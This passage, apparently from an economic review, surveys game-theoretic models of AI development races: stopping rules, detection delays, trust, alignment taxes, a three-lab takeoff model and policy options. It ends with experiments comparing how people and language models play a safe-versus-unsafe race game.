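The ceiling also depends on firms being unable to restart development once they stop. If they could, the threat of resuming might keep the race going past the ceiling or persuade both firms to stop much earlier. The result also changes if the technology stays dangerous after development stops. A firm then faces the existing hazard whether or not it continues, so its only reason to stop is that continuing would increase the hazard. A severe but constant hazard wouldn't end the race, and raising the hazard by the same amount at every level would prolong it, because firms would have less left to lose.

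### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay averaging 1/ω. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β of 0.25. The hazard λ is constant at 1, and firms discount future profits at a rate r of 0.1. Since the hazard is higher than the growth rate, both firms would stop immediately if they could see each other. A firm's discounted future profits are worth 10 times its current profit if both stop immediately, 1.18 times if both race forever, and 0.74 times if it stops immediately and its rival never does.

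Racing forever is an equilibrium if ω is below

rα/(λ − α + β)

In the example, the critical detection rate is 1/15, which means an average delay of 15 years if the unit of time is a year. Most real monitoring systems would detect faster than that. But the example is extreme, since firms that race have an expected life of only one year. If the hazard is 0.6 and the discount rate is 0.3, the critical delay is 2.3 years. When detection takes longer than the critical delay, stopping together is still an equilibrium, but so is racing forever.

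In this example, faster detection guarantees that the race ends, though not that it ends promptly. Each firm would rather stop second, so both may keep racing in the hope that the other stops first. A firm that holds out gains only the progress it makes after its rival stops and before it learns of the stop, while both firms lose as long as both keep racing. In their more general model, Fudenberg and Koh find that when detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the average detection delay.

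Governments may find it increasingly hard to detect secret progress quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause agreed by two countries, in which the one behind could secretly advance. As the time left to respond shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring, until it costs as much as they gain from cooperating. The timing depends most on how fast compute grows and how much monitoring costs.

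### When the rival might never stop

A firm may see its rival's actions quickly and still doubt that the rival will respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh give each firm some chance of being a "crazy type" that never stops. In practice, a rational firm would also never stop if it were convinced that its system was harmless.

Rational firms can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. If they plan to stop together, each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has really stopped. It resists the temptation if

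odds that the rival is rational × loss from waiting for proof ≥ loss from stopping alone

In the original example with an average delay of 2, waiting for proof lowers a firm's payoff from 10 to 5.45 if its rival is rational, a loss of 4.55. If the rival never stops, stopping lowers the firm's payoff from 1.18 to 0.74, a loss of 0.44. Stopping without proof is therefore worthwhile only if the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.096, a probability of 8.7 percent.

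At that delay, a firm needs more trust in its rival to stop first. If the rival is rational, the firm that stops first gets 3.24, which is 2.07 more than it would get by racing forever. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile only if the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.21, a probability of 17 percent.

These two thresholds divide trust into three ranges. If each firm thinks its rival is less than 8.7 percent likely to be rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 8.7 and 17 percent, rational firms can stop together at once, but they can also race forever because neither will stop first. Above 17 percent, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival would keep racing until it learned that the firm had stopped, which makes an endless race between two rational firms unlikely. At 50 percent, the chance of such a race is at most 4.4 percent.

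Faster detection moves the two thresholds in opposite directions:

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 | 12% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 7.9% |

Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can make a race impossible to stop, while much faster detection can make stopping possible again. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news of whether a rival has stopped takes 4 units of time to arrive, the firms can stop together. If it takes 2 units or 1, they can't, because the wait for proof is short enough that each would rather let the other stop first. If it takes half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will follow so soon.

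The trust needed in this example is low because racing is so destructive. With the milder hazard of 0.6 and the discount rate of 0.3, a delay of 2 gives thresholds of 64 percent for stopping together and 90 percent for stopping first. Two firms could then each believe the other is probably rational and still be certain to race.

### Keeping pace with safety research

Firms can also slow down without stopping altogether. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists let each firm choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it whenever it likes. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. If the more capable firm is a distance D above the threshold, the hazard is

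λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0

λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0

where λ₀ is any sudden jump in danger at the threshold and φ is the extra danger from going further beyond it. φ starts at zero and never falls, and it rises at a constant or slowing rate. A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

until a disaster ends both firms' profits. α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

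A firm that races moves at speed 1. If both firms pace themselves, they advance with the threshold at speed g and face no danger, so the alignment tax is 1 − g, the share of their speed that they give up. Whether they accept it depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under λ(D):

| Effective hazard | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
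|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only race |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Race or pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pace |

If both firms race, their profits grow faster than if both pace, by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than this, racing together is worth more to each firm than pacing together. Racing alone is worth at least as much as racing together, so no agreement to pace can last. If a firm's rival always races, the firm gives up growth of (1 − g)α by slowing down, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. If the hazard is higher than (1 − g)α, a firm in the lead gains by keeping to the threshold for a while, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

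These cutoffs also give the largest tax the firms would accept. Suppose a year of progress at full speed raises a firm's profits at a rate of 20 percent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10 percent, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant 7.5 percent a year. The firms can then agree to give up as much as 75 percent of their speed. If pacing requires giving up less than 37.5 percent, racing isn't an equilibrium. Between those figures, they pace only if each expects the other to. The firms in this model care only about lost profits, so firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would accept a larger tax.

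Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But if the danger grows in proportion to D and has no jump at the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities.

Whether firms pace each other also depends on where they start. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is ahead may slow down or pause while its rival catches up, and then they proceed together. But if both are already far above the threshold, they race, because pacing would mean waiting a long time in danger for safety research to catch up. Firms that put off an agreement for too long may therefore no longer want one.

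### Capabilities that stay inside the company

AI companies often have systems they haven't yet released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag L between building a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the rival can't see the capability, and it produces neither profit nor danger. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can therefore race unseen for that long and build a hidden lead of L(1 − g). Its rival then starts racing too, but can't close the gap.

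If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain pacing with any lag. If it is above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it with every lag, because each firm is willing to pace whatever the other does. Between the cutoffs, when λ(D) also never reaches the upper one, they can sustain pacing only if L is no longer than some maximum. With the figures above and a discount rate of 30 percent a year, these are the largest slowdowns the firms could sustain:

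| Lag before a capability is public | Largest share of speed given up |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 3 months | 70% |
| 1 year | 61% |
| 2.7 years | 50% |
| Any length | 37.5% |

A lag of a few months makes little difference in this example, but AI development could move much faster. If every rate were ten times as high, a lag of just over three months would cut the largest slowdown to 50 percent.

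The paper concludes that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. It suggests giving access to an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. This would help only if the evaluator could see all the important work and the rival believed its reports. Even with no lag, firms whose hazard is between the two cutoffs might still race because each expects the other to.

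### How each kind of secrecy changes the tax

Not knowing who is ahead can raise or lower the tolerable tax. It raises the tolerable tax for level rivals in a highly decisive race, because they would abandon nearly all their precautions if they knew they were level. It lowers the tolerable tax for a leader that would be much more careful if it knew the size of its lead. The more decisive the race is, the more likely secrecy about capabilities is to raise the average tolerable tax across all possible gaps.

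When firms can't see whether a rival has slowed down, the largest alignment tax that can survive is either lower or unchanged. In the pacing example, the largest sustainable slowdown falls from 75 percent of full speed towards 37.5 percent as the lag in seeing a rival's pace grows. Firms would accept the remaining slowdown without any promise from their rival. This remainder grows with the hazard, so this secrecy does the most damage when firms see the danger as moderate.

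Not knowing whether a rival is rational lowers the alignment tax that can survive the race, and can lower it to zero. In *Racing to Ruin*, two rational firms race until disaster if each doubts the other's rationality enough, although both would be far better off stopping. Better monitoring can't fully replace trust, because even with instant detection, each firm in the original example will stop first only if it thinks its rival is at least 4.7 percent likely to be rational.

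If an inspector publishes each company's full capabilities, the companies can see whether their rivals have slowed down, but two close rivals can also see that they are close. In a highly decisive race, it would be safer for the inspector to report only whether each company was keeping to the agreed speed. The rivals would then know whether the agreement was holding without learning how little it would take to overtake each other.

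## A three-company race measured in months

How much a company will slow down depends partly on how much safety it gains for each month it gives up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which the economist Li Gan released in November 2026, estimates what a month is worth. It models three laboratories racing through the same takeoff as in Gan's work on compute, from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts.

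### The rules

Throughout the takeoff, each lab puts a constant share of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π.

A lab's chance of winning the prize, p, depends on its arrival date T:

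p = e^(−κT) / (the sum of the same term over all labs)

This is the S-shaped curve from the break-even calculation, extended to more than two developers, with κ equal to 1/σ. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. If κ is 0, every lab is equally likely to win regardless of its head start, and the higher κ is, the more a head start matters.

A lab's expected payoff is

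e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

Here r is the monthly discount rate and H is the cumulative hazard from all the labs, so e^(−H) is the chance of no catastrophe. The payoff excludes income from customers, so a lab's only reason to go slower than it could is to reduce the hazard. The fastest possible takeoff, with 95 percent of compute in capability research, lasts 14.6 months, and any time a lab takes beyond that is an alignment tax.

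Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, and in the baseline a year of ordinary safety research cuts all later hazard by 64 percent. But slowing down also means more months with dangerous systems in use.

### Where the numbers come from

Four of the inputs come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, three companies go through a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an AI takeover. A government cap on each company's risk would lower that chance to about 40 percent. The group offered these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed and the danger.

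Gan also assumes that the prize is half of everything the labs could end up with, and that three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the climb in capability. At full speed, that second half takes the last three months.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, then fits two more numbers to the scenario. The first is the productivity of safety research, set so that a 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured this productivity in terms of hazard. The second is κ, set so that three racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research. The 18-month race with a 75 percent risk is therefore an input to the model, and the results are about how the race changes when something else changes.

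Real companies' spending is roughly in line with the 50 percent. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. In the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that includes safety work and free users.

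The fitted κ is 0.075 per month, so σ is 13.3 months. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. The baseline is far from a winner-take-all race, because luck matters a great deal and the losers keep their businesses.

### What a month has to buy

Let V be the fall in cumulative hazard if every lab takes one month longer. At 50 percent research, V is 8.3 percent, or 0.083, because the extra safety knowledge removes 10.8 percent and the extra month of exposure adds back about 2.6 percent. That would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 73 percent.

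Now suppose N labs are level and one of them considers a month's delay on its own. The total hazard falls by only V/N, because the other labs carry on as before. The lab loses a fraction r of its payoff by waiting a month longer for it. It also becomes less likely to win the prize, which costs it a further κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything at stake. It accepts the delay if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

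or, multiplying by N,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, every lab delays by the same month. The hazard falls by the whole of V and nobody's chance of winning changes, so the labs as a group do best to accept the delay if

V ≥ r

In the baseline, r is 0.25 percent. A racing lab needs a safety gain of 0.75 percent for the terms in r and another 7.5 percent for the prize, a total of 8.3 percent, before it will give up a month. That is 33 times the 0.25 percent needed under the common rule.

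V falls as the labs slow down, because less hazard is left to remove. Racing labs stop slowing when research gets 50 percent of compute and V is 8.3 percent. Under a shared rule, they keep slowing until V reaches 0.25 percent. Research then gets 0.06 percent of compute, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk is 6 percent. Each lab's expected payoff under this rule, according to the payoff formula, is more than three times what it gets by racing.

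A delay of more than four years works only if nobody outside the agreement catches up. If a rival abroad limits the delay to 12 months, the best common rule leaves 7.7 percent of compute for research and the risk is 47 percent.

Racing labs go faster than the common rule because they compete for the prize and because each counts only a third of the hazard it creates. How much of the difference each cause explains depends on which is removed first, because the two multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of its hazard gives three times as much weight to every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the labs would cut research to 0.33 percent and the risk would be 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab instead counted all of its own hazard but still competed for the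 prize, research would fall to 3.1 percent and the risk to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that would close only the last 39 percent of the gap.

### A more decisive race

The tax shrinks quickly as arriving early matters more. These are the results for three labs at different values of κ, with the tax measured against the fastest possible takeoff:

| Effect of a year's lead on a lab's odds | σ (months) | Research share | Takeoff (months) | Tax (months) | Risk |
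|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 0.33% | 55 | 40 | 12% |
| × 1.6 (half of baseline κ) | 26.7 | 8% | 29.4 | 14.8 | 49% |
| × 2.1 | 16.4 | 25% | 22.1 | 7.5 | 66% |
| × 2.5 (baseline) | 13.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 3.4 | 75% |
| × 2.7 | 12.2 | 75% | 15.8 | 1.2 | 79% |
| × 6.0 (double baseline κ) | 6.7 | 95% | 14.6 | 0 | 81% |

The tax disappears long before the race is winner-take-all. When κ is twice the baseline, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals still loses the prize a quarter of the time, yet no lab gives up any speed. Raising κ further changes nothing, because research is capped at 95 percent. Even if the first lab to arrive always won, a lab that gave up on the prize and slowed down would lose about a quarter of its expected payoff.

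The break-even calculation allowed a much larger tax at the same σ of 6.7 months. With a 50 percent chance of disaster, a developer level with its rival would accept a tax of more than seven months. But that calculation assumed that the tax removed all the danger from the developer's own system and that a losing system did no harm. In Gan's model, a month of tax removes only part of a lab's own hazard, and the lab remains exposed to the hazard from its rivals.

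A larger prize has much the same effect as a more decisive contest. Raising the prize from a quarter to three quarters of what is at stake increases the share of compute that the labs put into research from 8 to 95 percent. If the losers kept nothing, a racing lab would need V to be at least 15.75 percent, which is higher than V ever gets in the baseline. A fully winner-take-all prize therefore eliminates the tax even when luck matters as much as it does in the baseline.

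Adding labs also raises the V required, because each lab is then responsible for a smaller share of the hazard and has one more rival to take the prize from. V must be 5.0 percent with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Two labs put 11 percent of their compute into research and take 27.7 months, with a risk of 53 percent. Four or five labs go as fast as possible, with a risk of 81 percent. Going from three labs to two would raise the tax from 3.4 months to about 13.

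These figures assume that the total hazard at a given research share is the same however many labs there are. If every extra lab adds its own hazard, the pressure from the prize is strongest with three labs and each may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises with every lab from one to five. Each lab also has its own compute, whereas the labs in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool. In Polborn's model, extra players made a catastrophe less likely, but the risk there depended on the least careful player, while here it depends on the average across labs.

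### Requiring more safety research

A government could require every lab to spend more on safety without limiting its speed. If the required share rises from 5 to 10 percent of compute, racing labs increase capability research from 50 to 59 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 67.5 percent. If the required share rises to 25 percent, they put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the risk falls to 53.6 percent.

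The faster race explains only part of that disappointing result. By the model's equations, the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if the labs had kept capabilities research at 50 percent, so speeding up loses roughly a quarter of the benefit. The larger problem is that the safety research has too few months to work. With the same 25 percent for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk is 4.1 percent. Real labs would probably speed up less than the model's do, because spending 25 percent on safety and 75 percent on capabilities leaves no compute to serve customers, and the payoff formula includes no penalty for that.

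The AI Futures Project suggests combining a 25 percent minimum for safety with a 70 percent minimum for customers, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's model, this split would stretch the takeoff to about 33 months and lower the risk to about 12 percent. The 15-month delay is longer than the year or so the group thinks China would need to catch up if American development stopped. If some of the safety research also advanced capabilities, as the group expects, the delay would be shorter and the risk higher.

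Gan uses the results for safety spending to assess the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. The accord leaves each lab free to choose its research share, so in the model it doesn't change what a lab gains from speed, and the race continues at the same pace. Audits might still lead labs to spend more on safety, with the modest effect described above. They could also make safety research more productive, but labs would respond by racing faster, which would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

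The verdict is convincing about the incentive to race, but less convincing about audits. An auditor might discover that a particular system was dangerous, and the company might then stop. A model in which every lab fixes its research share at the start can't include that possibility. Gan also doesn't try to measure how well the accord's oversight would work.

### When one lab slows down alone

A single lab's restraint achieves between 27 and 30 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three:

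| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk | Risk if all three had the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In the last row, one lab almost stops. If its rivals ignored this, the risk would fall from 75 to 61 percent, because a third of the hazard would nearly disappear. The rivals also slow down somewhat, which lowers the risk further, to 57 percent. The restrained lab arrives about four years after them and has roughly a 1 percent chance of winning the prize. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though everyone is safer.

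When one lab cuts back, its rivals may not follow. They become more likely to win, which gives them more to protect from a catastrophe but also changes how much another month of speed would improve their chances. They slow down in response to a small cut only if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2). In the baseline both are 3, so rivals don't respond to a small cut. If the prize were smaller relative to the labs' other business, they would speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a credible promise of restraint makes competitors slow down, but a lab that relied on that result could find that its rivals don't.

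In this model, a voluntary pledge by all three labs to follow the common rule would collapse, because each lab would be better off speeding up again. Another month of delay is worthwhile for a lab acting alone only if it removes at least 8.3 percent of the hazard, and at the common rule's pace it removes far less.

### Publishing every finding

Even without a speed limit, competing labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because they would then share a single frontier. A lab that did more research would bring every lab's arrival forward equally, so it couldn't improve its own chance of winning. Its research would also increase the shared hazard and hasten the shared arrival date in the same proportion, so it would weigh the two as the group does and keep slowing until V reached r.

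Publishing only how capable each lab's systems are, as in the earlier models of secrecy, wouldn't have this effect, because close rivals could still overtake each other.

Real releases fall short of this. A company that publishes after a delay keeps a head start for the length of the delay, and one that keeps some of its research private has a reason to rush that research. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. The AI Futures Project thinks it would be better for the United States to open all of its AI research as part of an international deal than to do so alone, although it notes that this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway. For domestic regulation, it would only require companies to publish work done on compute reserved for safety. A company that used that compute for capabilities would pay for all of the work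 and share the benefit with its competitors.

### Testing the assumptions

The results depend most on how dangerous the takeoff is. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a month's delay at 50 percent research removes only 1.7 percent of hazard. Gan refits κ to keep the labs at 50 percent research, and it has to fall so far that a year's lead raises a lab's odds by only about 12 percent. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, and removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if we average over both orders of removal. The fitted κ depends on the assumed danger, so it isn't evidence of how much the market rewards early arrival. If κ stays at 0.075 instead, the labs give up no speed and the risk is about 29 percent.

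If the risk from a full-speed takeoff is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ is consistent with labs putting only half of their compute into research. A month of delay is then worth so little that they would put in more than half even if speed had no effect on the prize. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk from AI are 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't specific to a full-speed takeoff, so Gan reasonably expects the right figure for the model to be higher. But developers who believed them would accept very little delay.

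If the total danger stays the same, a shorter takeoff makes each month of exposure more dangerous. In a nine-month takeoff, the value of a month at 50 percent research falls from 8.3 to about 4.6 percent. No κ makes 50 percent an equilibrium if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, because a lab whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better either by slowing almost to a halt or by going as fast as possible. With κ held at 0.075, the labs race at the 95 percent limit when the takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months, and they give up about eight months when it lasts 36. The median forecasts that Gan cites run from 9 to 18 months, a range that includes the baseline as well as the 9- and 12-month takeoffs, in which the labs race with no tax.

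The tax also depends on how productive safety research is. At three quarters of the assumed productivity, racing labs go to the limit and the risk is 89 percent. At half the assumed productivity, Gan finds no equilibrium in which the labs all choose the same share. If safety research achieved nothing, a month of delay would only add exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down.

The constant research share probably makes delay look less worthwhile than it could be. The AI Futures Project points out that limiting research to a fixed share of compute adds most of the extra time at fairly low capability, but time is most valuable late in the takeoff, when the systems are more dangerous and can help more with safety. A lab that could save its slowdown for the last few months might get more safety from each month, and so could accept a larger tax for the same loss of position.

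## How people and language models play the race

The laboratories in Gan's model work out what a month's delay is worth and act on the answer, but real decision-makers may not calculate so carefully. Researchers had paid volunteers play a simple race game in 2024 and 2025, and later tested language models on it. The game comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which used it to study how safe and unsafe habits spread among developers that copy whoever is doing well.

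### A race in which success spreads

Two developers each need W steps to finish. In every round, a safe developer pays a cost c and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at speed s > 1, so it finishes in W/s rounds. The two split revenue b each round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize B. A developer that is always unsafe loses everything with probability q.

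The alignment tax therefore has two parts, a cost (c) and a delay (s). With c = 1, b = 4 and s = 1.5, a developer earns this much per round, before any prize or setback:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Being safe costs a developer 1.4 a round, whatever its rival does. Of that, 1 is the direct cost and 0.4 is revenue it loses to its rival by being slower.

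Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that race each other in pairs, rather than assuming that developers reason their way to an equilibrium. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with another's, and the higher the other's payoff is relative to its own, the more likely it is to copy the other's strategy. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. A large population usually ends up adopting the strategy that does better against an opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

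In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the revenue along the way. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, if it avoids a setback. It also gets there sooner, which makes its winnings s times as large per round. Safe play spreads if

½ + 0 > s(1 − q)(1 + ½), or q > 1 − 1/(3s)

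At s = 1.5, safe play takes over only if the risk is above 78 percent. But all developers would be better off playing safe at any risk above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe play takes over even though it leaves everyone worse off.

Solving the formula for s gives the largest speed disadvantage that safe play can survive, s = 1/(3(1 − q)). At a risk of 90 percent, safe developers survive against rivals up to 3.3 times as fast. At any risk below 67 percent, they can't survive even the smallest disadvantage, because the faster developer always wins. In the break-even calculation, two evenly matched rivals in a fully decisive race could both stay safe at a risk of 50 percent if they trusted each other. Under imitation, the risk must be higher for safe play to survive, because a safe strategy also has to do well enough against unsafe ones. With five developers and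 s = 1.5, the threshold rises from 78 to 94 percent.

In a long race, the revenue matters more than the prize. With the payoffs in the table, developers that are always safe become more common if the risk is above 64 percent. That threshold would be 50 percent if safety cost money but didn't slow developers down, and 18 percent if it slowed them down but cost no money.

A third strategy, conditional safety, does better. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. In a long race, this strategy spreads whenever q is above c/b, which is 25 percent here, so the largest cost it can bear is q × b, regardless of speed. But this threshold makes the strategy look better than it is, because the payoffs leave out the risk the developer takes when it copies an unsafe rival. It follows just behind and collects the same revenue, while only the winner faces the danger.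 If it faced the same danger as its rival, the threshold would be 50 percent.

Inspection works better in long races than in short ones. If inspectors catch half of all unsafe rounds and the offender loses that round's revenue, the strategy of always playing safe spreads in a long race at any level of risk. The same penalty has little effect in a short race because it doesn't reduce the prize.

Unsafe play also depends on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the same game on networks where a few developers have many direct rivals and most have few. Unsafe play fell under almost all conditions. Putting developers on a regular grid, each with four rivals, changed very little.

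The imitation method suits an industry with many product races, where firms can see what worked and copy it. It is less suited to a single race for a decisive strategic advantage, because firms have no later race in which to use what they learned.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the model into an online game. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed it. Each played a company racing against one other participant and chose safe or unsafe development each round, with the payoffs in the table above. A safe choice moved the company 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending the race, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

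Only the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of their choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The players could see each other's choices, progress and risk after every round.

These are the average earnings, in points, for players who never change their choice:

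| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe against safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the 60 and 90 percent risk levels, two players who could choose only once would do best to agree on safety. But they choose every round, and the race is fully decisive, so one unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to beat a rival who is always safe. Even at the 90 percent level, that choice carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and it raises expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. A player deciding whether to stay safe for one more round therefore faces much less risk than the stated 60 or 90 percent.

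Fernández Domingos and Han ran the imitation model on this game, adding a strategy that opens with an unsafe move and then copies its rival. When imitation was fairly reliable, the model predicted unsafe play 99 percent of the time at the lowest risk level, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. From the second round on, people played unsafe 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time at those levels. The model came close to the data only when imitation was much noisier.

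The results supported none of the main predictions that the researchers had registered in advance. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference, although it cut the expected earnings of an always-unsafe pair by three quarters. People who preferred riskier gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose unsafe development. Unsafe play was about a third of a standard deviation higher in the 10 percent group, but the researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the others. After they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

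The rival's last choice mattered much more. If a player's own last choice was safe, the player's odds of choosing unsafe next were 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen unsafe as when the rival had chosen safe. If the player's own last choice was unsafe, the odds were 2.7 times as high. For a player otherwise equally likely to press either button, that means a 65 or 73 percent chance of choosing unsafe.

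### Whether the player behind takes more risks

In the break-even calculation, a developer that is behind accepts the smallest tax. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* makes a similar prediction, since a firm that is strictly behind always races in its pacing equilibrium. The experiment supports this only in part. These are the changes in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step that a player was ahead, calculated from the most detailed of the paper's regressions:

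| Choices in the previous round | Change in odds per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −7% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

When both players had just played safe, leaders were more careful and laggards less so, as predicted. The effect was modest. A player with an even chance of choosing unsafe when level would have a 43 percent chance when one step ahead and 57 percent when one step behind. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed.

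The reversal probably reflects who gets ahead. The only way to gain a full step in this game is to make two more unsafe choices than the rival, so the leaders include many people who were already inclined to choose the unsafe option. As a result, being in front appears to make people more reckless than it really does. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their estimates aren't causal, and they hadn't planned the analyses behind the findings on position in advance. The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. An experiment that randomly gave some players a head start could separate the effect of a lead from the habits that produced it.

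In theory, the difference should also be bigger. A player one step ahead can choose safe while the rival chooses unsafe and still be in front. At the two higher risk levels, choosing safe from this position gives up 1.4 points and avoids a risk worth several times as much, but many people who were ahead chose unsafe anyway.

Competitors with more to gain adjust how much risk they take to their rank. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at world and European championships between 1990 and 2006. Lifters announce the weight they will attempt, and a heavier weight is a bigger gamble. Athletes in sixth place announced 1.8 kilograms more than they did in first, half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Below sixth place they took smaller gambles, and below 17th their gambles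 were no larger than in first.

This pattern differs from the break-even table, where the acceptable tax keeps falling as a developer drops back, though more and more slowly. It looks more like the model by Jensen and colleagues when a disaster is worse than losing, where a developer that is far behind becomes careful again because it has little left to win. If developers resemble weightlifters, the close challenger would be the least willing to accept an alignment tax, rather than the developer in last place.

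### What language models did

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen unsafe 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe 22 and 33 percent of the time, respectively. Google's three models, Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite, ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

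The models also reacted very differently to danger:

| Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model's prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly to the level of risk, choosing the unsafe option almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The Gemini models also chose it less often as the risk rose, but the two OpenAI models showed no such trend.

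A model could choose unsafe about as often as people and still play differently. GPT-5.4-nano's average rate was within two percentage points of the human one, but the rival's last move, which was the strongest predictor of what people did next, was one of the weakest for the model. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival much as people did, but chose unsafe less than half as often. People also varied far more from one another than most models did across repeated runs. When Pham and colleagues grouped the games by their sequence of moves, human players appeared in all eleven groups and Claude Opus 5 in only two.

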